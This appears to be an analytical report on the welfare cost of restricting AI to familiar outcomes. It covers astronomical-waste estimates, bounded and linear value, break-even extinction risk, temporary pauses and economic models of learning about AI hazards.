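*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives people forgo by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It gives one estimate for minds running on computers powered by stars and another for biological people.

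| | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Lives each star can support at once | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | Over 10^13 |

The figure of 10^25 comes from dividing the 10^42 operations per second of computing power available around a star by the 10^17 that a human brain needs. Even the biological estimate implies a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

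Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed, because a delay loses only some of these lives and a catastrophe could lose them all. If the galaxies could support life for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total. *Existential risk* is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Cutting it by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total, which is worth a delay of 10 million years, or more if the galaxies last longer.

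The argument gives later lives the same weight as earlier ones. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, but it fails at the rates economists normally use. At 3% a year, ten trillion people living 1,000 years from now would count for less than two people living today. Settling a supercluster would take many millions of years, so an analyst who uses such a rate in effect excludes the people who would live there.

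### Permanent and temporary restrictions

A restriction that permanently kept ten billion people on Earth would allow only a ten-trillionth of the 10^23 biological lives the supercluster could support at once. The restriction would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

But outcome-conservative AI limits only what AI brings about. If people settled the stars without its help but arrived 10,000 years later, they would lose 10,000 years out of a billion, or 0.001%. An analyst who treats the loss as nearly total assumes that people would never get there on their own, or that the restriction would stop them too.

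A restriction that delayed settlement by 100 years would lose only a ten-millionth of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points. But if nuclear war, pandemics and other threats have a 0.01% chance each year of ending civilization for good, and settling other stars would remove that risk, then waiting 100 years adds about one percentage point of risk. That added risk loses 100,000 times as much expected value as the delay itself, so the restriction would have to lower the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

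People alive today would lose almost as much from a 100-year restriction as from a permanent one, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

A temporary restriction could also become permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and by then has AI that can keep the regime in place indefinitely. A worldwide restriction on AI raises a similar danger because whoever enforced it would hold a lot of power. A 1% chance that the restriction never ends and people never reach the stars would reduce expected value about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

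A permanent loss can matter even if it is only partial. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable forever. The future would be worth 95% of its potential with the government, compared with an expected 99% without it.

### How much a common-sense utopia could be worth

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether a future that seems wonderful by ordinary standards could still fall far short of the best one. They give extinction a value of 0 and give a value of 1 to the *best feasible future*, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth 0.3, for example, is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

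Their *common-sense utopia* has a hundred billion very happy people at any time, living on Earth or beyond. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Outcome-conservative AI could hardly produce anything better, so the value of this utopia is a reasonable upper limit on how good the familiar world could be.

One reason a future confined to the Milky Way might be worth little is its size. People could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is *linear*, meaning proportional to the resources people use well, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

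Another reason is that a single flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of their examples, five of the six factors score between 0.87 and 0.99, but the sixth scores 0.03, so the future's value is only 0.02. The flaw could be how people treat digital minds, and the people living in that future might not notice it.

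If there are five independent factors and each takes a random value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. If the factors always rose and fell together, perhaps because wise societies do well at everything, the average would be about 0.17.

Population size matters much less if value is *bounded*, meaning that the total across people levels off towards a maximum as the number of good lives grows. This is different from the curvature used for income, which describes how much one person gains from more money.

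To compare the two cases, suppose that without further AI there are ten billion people whose lives are half as good as those in the common-sense utopia. We can count them as five billion wonderful lives. In the familiar world, either the same ten billion people have wonderful lives or a hundred billion people do, as in the utopia. In the unrestricted world, people build one such utopia around each of the 10^22 stars they can reach, for a total of 10^33 wonderful lives. All three worlds last equally long.

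For the bounded case, we can use a simple curve:

value = W / (W + H)

Here W is the number of wonderful lives at any time, and H is the number at which value reaches half its maximum. The unrestricted world is practically at the maximum, so the familiar share is

(familiar W − W without further AI) / (familiar W + H)

| How value rises with the number of lives | Familiar share with 10 billion wonderful lives | Familiar share with 100 billion |
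|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 × 10^−24 | About 10^−22 |
| Bounded, H = 250 billion | 2% | 27% |
| Bounded, H = 25 billion | 14% | 76% |
| Bounded, H = 2.5 billion | 40% | 93% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a bounded view by valuing the common-sense utopia at 0.8, which matches an H of 25 billion. At that H, the familiar share is still only 14% if the population stays at ten billion. An analyst who assumes bounded value therefore also has to decide how large a population familiar conditions allow.

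A tiny share doesn't mean the familiar world would be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth 0.00001 of the best as barren or hollow. Our own world without any harm or pain might be worth no more than that.

### Whether value has a ceiling

Linear value leads to conclusions that most people would reject. MacAskill and Assadi admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction when people could have a common-sense utopia for certain. If value is linear, the gamble is easily the better option. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in Forethought's *Better Futures* that someone could rate the gamble as more valuable and still think it wrong to take. That avoids the conclusion that people should take the gamble, but rating it as more valuable still seems absurd.

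Nobody has found a ceiling on value that works well. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, alien civilizations may already have created so much value that humanity can add only a tiny fraction more. Over that small range, value is practically linear.

If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the theory needs a rule for counting suffering. One option is to limit good and bad separately. But if a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit, one star system of comparable suffering gets more than halfway to the lower one. A civilization spread across 10^22 stars would then lose over half its value if one part in 10^22 of it were bad. The other option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Adding a single happy star system to a future with vast amounts of both could then turn it from worthless to nearly perfect.

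Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that draws on work with Christian Tarsney, proposes a ceiling on total value with a clearer rationale. On this view, each further copy of an experience adds less value, so a billion identical happy lives are worth less than a billion equally happy but varied ones. Total value has a maximum because there are only so many kinds of good experience. MacAskill concedes that the theory's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

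This theory might not raise the familiar share by much. Value stays nearly linear until there are many very similar experiences, and keeping outcomes familiar would probably exclude many of the new kinds of experience that add the most value.

### Whether possible people matter

The person-affecting view avoids astronomical numbers because people who never exist can't be worse off. But the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that if merely possible people don't count, it is hard to explain why it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable.

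The *nonidentity problem* is probably the most serious objection here. Suppose a government policy uses up a country's resources and also changes who is born. The people who later live in poverty would never have existed under a better policy, so the policy isn't worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong. For the same reason, a strict person-affecting estimate would ignore nearly all the effects that restricting AI has on later generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit concluded from this problem that the right theory won't be person-affecting.

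Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* adds a dilemma based on imagined cases in which one person splits into two. Person-affecting views either face versions of their rivals' problems in these cases or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

Impersonal theories also have serious problems. Many imply the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Bostrom's work doesn't settle the matter, because his 2026 timing model is person-affecting and he left the impersonal analysis for future work.

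### Whether unsettled values can support such numbers

People have settled judgments about familiar conditions, but these estimates depend on judgments about very unfamiliar ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that theories of well-being agree about ordinary lives but diverge elsewhere. A future full of machines in constant bliss could be nearly ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and achievement.

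This uncertainty supports waiting more than it supports a permanent restriction, because people might settle more of these questions before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that governments have to reauthorize. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes MacAskill's similar goal of *viatopia*, a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. But if Steiner is right that there is no fact about what people would want in strange enough worlds, waiting won't produce an answer.

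The empirical assumptions are also open to doubt. The podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk* discusses the mistake of ignoring background risk. If the 0.01% yearly risk from the earlier example never fell, even after people had settled other stars, humanity could expect to last only about 10,000 years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 100 years rather than ten million.

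Defenders of the larger figure can reply that a single disaster is unlikely to reach many star systems at once. Even a 1% chance that space settlement makes humanity safe for a billion years gives an expected future of ten million years. This is a fair reply, but nearly all of the estimate then depends on the 1% figure, which nobody knows how to check.

### Reporting the two views

An analyst should report the person-affecting and impersonal results separately. For the impersonal result, the analyst should also state what was assumed about how long the restriction lasts, how value rises with the number of lives, and whether people could settle the stars without unrestricted AI.

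The average depends on how value is compared across the views, as well as on how likely each view is to be right. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, three views are equally likely. If the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, for an average of 0.53. If the utopia is instead worth 1 on all three, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1.25 on each of the others. Its average value is then about 3,334, and the utopia is worth only 0.03% of that.

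Both calculations use the same probabilities, but their answers differ by a factor of almost 1,800. Anyone who publishes an average should therefore state the probability they gave each view and which outcome they assumed to be equally valuable on all of them.

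## Computing the opportunity cost and testing its assumptions

Combining income and lifespan gives one estimate of what people alive today would gain. The estimate is illustrative arithmetic, not a published forecast. It leaves out future populations, and including them could shrink the familiar share almost to zero.

value = utility per year × discounted years of life

Utility per year comes from Jones's model with a gamma of 2, which gives 7 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today. The remaining years of life come from Bostrom's model, with constant death rates and a 3% discount rate. Familiar AI raises income fourfold and adds two decades of life. Unrestricted AI raises income 55-fold and ends ageing. For simplicity, all the gains arrive at once.

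| World | Income | Utility per year | Years left | Discounted years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1 | 6.00 | 40 | 18.2 | 109.1 |
| Familiar | 4 | 6.75 | 60 | 21.4 | 144.6 |
| Unrestricted | 55 | 6.98 | 1,400 | 32.6 | 227.3 |

The familiar share is (144.6 − 109.1) / (227.3 − 109.1), or 30%. The opportunity cost is 227.3 − 144.6, or 82.7 units per person. One unit is worth a year of present consumption, at the value an extra dollar has today. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the opportunity cost is about $3.3 million over a lifetime.

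More than 90% of the opportunity cost comes from longer lives. Raising income 55-fold instead of fourfold adds only 3% to yearly utility when gamma is 2, whereas ending ageing adds about 50% to the discounted years of life.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and lists the largest changes in the share first.

| Assumption changed | Familiar share |
|---|---|
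| None | 30% |
| Ending ageing counts as familiar | 94% |
| No AI ends ageing (60 years left in both AI worlds) | 88% |
| No discounting | 2% |
| Everyone lives exactly the stated number of years | 52% |
| People start with a quarter of American income | 43% |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 21% |
| Familiar AI adds one decade of life instead of two | 22% |
| Gamma of 1 | 23% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 37% |
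| Familiar AI doubles income instead of quadrupling it | 26% |
| A year of life is worth 13.75 years of consumption instead of 6 | 26% |
| Unrestricted AI raises income tenfold instead of 55-fold | 31% |

The assumptions about ageing matter most. An analyst who thinks a world without ageing is familiar, or who doubts that any AI could end ageing, will conclude that outcome-conservative AI could provide most of the value. Dropping the discount rate changes that share by fewer percentage points, but divides it by 17.

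The main estimate assumes constant death rates, which is convenient but unrealistic. If everyone instead lives exactly the stated number of years, the share is 52%. The share is also 52% if people's remaining years are spread evenly from 0 to 80 without further AI, familiar AI gives each person 20 more, and the assumptions about the unrestricted world don't change. About half is therefore a better estimate than 30% for someone who accepts the other assumptions.

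Jones's utility function describes Americans. For the average person in the world, whose income is roughly a quarter of the average American's, the share is 43%. This figure is rough because, at that income, the formula makes a year of life worth only 0.75 years of consumption, and Jones notes that the value probably shouldn't fall below one.

The row with 13.75 years of consumption corrects an inconsistency in discounting. Jones's $250,000 for a year of life assumes 40 undiscounted years. If we discount at 3%, the same $10 million value of a statistical life is spread over only 18.2 discounted years, so each is worth $550,000. The correction hardly changes the familiar share, but it doubles the opportunity cost to about $6.8 million. The estimate of the share can therefore be fairly reliable even when the estimate of the cost is very unreliable.

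Changing one assumption at a time also hides how assumptions interact. Curvature, for example, matters much more to readers who are sceptical about very long lives. In the main estimate, lowering gamma from 2 to 1 reduces the share by only 7 percentage points. If no AI ends ageing, the same change reduces it from 88% to 47%, because the two AI worlds then differ only in income.

### How much risk would cancel the advantage

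So far the unrestricted world has gone well by assumption. Suppose instead that it has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, an outcome we value at zero, and that the restricted path is safe. The two paths are equally good when

(1 − p) × unrestricted value = familiar value

so that

break-even risk = 1 − familiar value / unrestricted value

In the main estimate, this is 1 − 144.6 / 227.3, or 36%. Jones's rule for acceptable risk has the same form but compares AI with a world without it, which would give 52% here.

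The restricted path may not be safe either, since the restriction might fail or people might misuse the AI's discoveries. Bostrom also points out that a world without superintelligence still faces other existential risks, some of which superintelligence might reduce. If the restricted path has a probability r of catastrophe, the formula becomes

break-even risk = 1 − (1 − r) × familiar value / unrestricted value

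| Case | Restricted path safe | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 36% | 40% | 43% |
| Gamma of 1 | 51% | 54% | 56% |
| No discounting | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| No AI ends ageing | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Ending ageing counts as familiar | 3% | 8% | 13% |

The last two rows match because in each, the two AI worlds offer equally long lives and differ only in income. With a gamma of 2, that extra income justifies only about three percentage points of extra risk.

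A restriction might also lower the risk by some proportion rather than to a fixed level. If it only halved the risk, the break-even risk in the main estimate would be 53%. An argument for restricting AI therefore needs evidence both that unrestricted AI is dangerous and that the restriction would work.

Valuing catastrophe at zero is another simplification. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If people survived with half the value they would have had without further AI, the break-even risk would rise to 48%. It would fall to 25% if the catastrophe were as bad as life without further AI is good, for example because survivors suffered terribly.

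The break-even risk also differs between people. It is 53% for someone with ten years left to live who would gain another 20 from familiar AI, and 30% for someone with 60 years left and the same gain. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

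### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner get much lower figures when they compare an economy transformed by AI with one that grows at 1.75% a year without any risk from AI. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% at a gamma of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the 0.0028 in their table is a probability, which equals 0.28%.)

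Curvature is only part of the explanation. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply a value of about 47,000 for today's consumption. At a gamma of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For an American, 47,000 years of consumption is nearly $1.9 billion.

People don't behave as if their lives were worth that much, so Jones's calibration is much more plausible. The 0.001% figure results from a choice of units, so it isn't evidence about gamma.

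### What a temporary restriction costs

A restriction that ends after some years costs less than a permanent one. Suppose people live in the familiar world for T years and the survivors then enter the unrestricted world. With the main estimate's death rates and discounting, the cost is

82.7 × (1 − e^(−0.0467 × T))

where 0.0467 is the 3% discount rate plus the familiar world's death rate of 1/60 a year.

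Waiting may still be worthwhile if it makes unrestricted AI safer. The table shows how far the risk of launching must fall, from an assumed 20% now, to justify each wait.

| Length of restriction | Cost, relative to a permanent one | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 19.2% |
| 5 years | 21% | 15.7% |
| 10 years | 37% | 10.3% |
| 20 years | 61% | No reduction is enough |

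In this example, waiting longer than about 17 years would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. If the initial risk were above the break-even level of 36%, even a permanent restriction would be better than launching now.

These figures leave out side effects. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends. The prospect of regulation can also discourage innovation before any rule takes effect. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

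### Learning by waiting

The fall in risk is an assumption in the table. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a different benefit of going slowly, which is that society finds out whether the technology is dangerous before too many industries depend on it.

In the model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society uses Bayes' rule to lower its estimate of the probability that one is coming, from 20% at the start to 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

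A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current estimate of the danger, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive (5%), and η is the chance of being unable to switch back (50%). The loss from being stuck is the old technology's discounted future output minus the new technology's future output net of damage. Sectors where the new technology would do the least harm switch first.

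Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Solving their condition for the least harmful sectors gives the opposite pattern. Those sectors should switch after about 18 years at 2.6% and about 9 at 3.8%.

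More harmful sectors should wait longer before adopting the faster technology because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in present value, so being stuck with it causes a very large total loss.

This result requires the damage to be at least as large as the new technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement should speed up adoption. The model also works only when growth is below the discount rate, so it can't represent the 10% growth in Jones's scenarios. Its figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore poor estimates of how long anyone should restrict advanced AI.

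Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too early when they don't pay for all the harm they cause. One remedy is a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely while the others wait until it seems safe. This gives up less value than making every sector wait.

### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast no matter how widely people use the technology. Gans instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from its use, and reaches a different conclusion. Under that assumption, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, which generally favors adopting quickly, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

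The choice between these models depends on the harm. Companies will probably learn how AI tutors affect children's reading only by letting some children use them, and a school can stop using a bad tutor. But nobody should test whether an AI would seize power by giving it the means to do so.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning and proposes a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company double its number of AI agents every six months, and tighten the limit if the agents begin causing serious accidents.

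They prove that such a cap gives the best possible guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much risk it wants to take. Even in the worst case, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, using only its own information. The firm in their model is more eager than society to take risks, so it goes slower than the cap only when it expects to learn something that could make it want to stop, and society benefits from that caution.

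With a finite number of technology levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that is *time-consistent*, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. Time-consistency is valuable for a temporary restriction because a firm that expects the regulator to give in may act to make that happen.

These results assume that scaling up is irreversible, that the firm undervalues harm or overvalues gains, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. A cap can't make an overcautious firm go faster. It also limits how far the technology spreads, not which outcomes it produces, so the 82.7 units in the main estimate don't measure the cap's opportunity cost.

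Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a lot from scaling up and it has not caused significant harm. This experience is some evidence for learning by doing, but it comes from systems much weaker than those that could end ageing or kill everyone.

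### When to pause and what to test

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when in AI's development a pause would help most. An early pause gives researchers knowledge they can use throughout the rest of development. But during a later pause, stronger models can make safety research more productive, and the knowledge gained has less time to go out of date. In one scenario, a 12-month pause shifts research computing to safety, so safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. In that scenario, an early pause is best if safety research stays equally productive throughout development and all its results carry over to later models.

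Developers could also make a launch depend on test results instead of setting a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If an AI's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the average is 25.5%. This is below the main estimate's break-even risk of 36%, so people would launch it.

If the AI fails one such test, its estimated risk rises to 49% and people should keep to familiar outcomes. If it passes, the estimate falls to 17% and they should launch it. The option to test first is worth about 7.3 units per person, or seven years of present consumption, even though the test is quite unreliable. The option would be worth nothing if people launched the AI regardless of the result.

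### Errors a reviewer should look for

Several common errors are detectable in an estimate of the familiar share or the opportunity cost. The table shows how each could affect the main estimate.

| Error | How it shows | Effect on the main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading GDP as welfare | The analyst gives no gamma, or every extra dollar has the same value | The familiar share of the income gain is 6% instead of 76% |
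| Using a short horizon | The totals stop while the unrestricted world is still pulling ahead | Stopping after 20 years raises the familiar share to 47% and lowers the break-even risk to 16% |
| Counting science twice | Research has its own entry, but income and health already include its results | Adding 20 units to both AI worlds raises the share to 40% and leaves the cost unchanged |
| Assuming unrestricted AI is safe | The analyst uses the opportunity cost to argue against a restriction but gives no probability of catastrophe | A 20% risk cuts unrestricted AI's advantage from 82.7 units to 37.2 |
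| Varying correlated assumptions separately | The analyst applies one average risk to every scenario | The estimate can favor the wrong path |

A reviewer can check how much the horizon matters by asking for the same totals with 20 more years added. RAND's compensation figures, for example, rise considerably with a longer horizon.

Correlated assumptions are harder to spot because each one can look reasonable on its own. Jones thinks AI's benefits and dangers probably go together, since an AI able to transform living standards is also most likely to threaten human survival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that unrestricted AI could end ageing but would have a 40% risk of killing everyone. In the other 50% of cases, it would be safe and raise income 55-fold, but add only 20 years of life.

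Averaging the benefits and risks separately gives a value of 188.5 units if all goes well and a risk of 20%. Unrestricted AI is then worth 151 units, more than the familiar world's 145. But the AI with the larger benefit also has the larger risk, so each case has to be calculated separately. This gives 136 units for the dangerous AI and 150 for the safe one, an average of 143, which is slightly less than the familiar world's value. If people could find out which kind of AI they had before deciding, they would restrict only the dangerous one and could expect 147 units.
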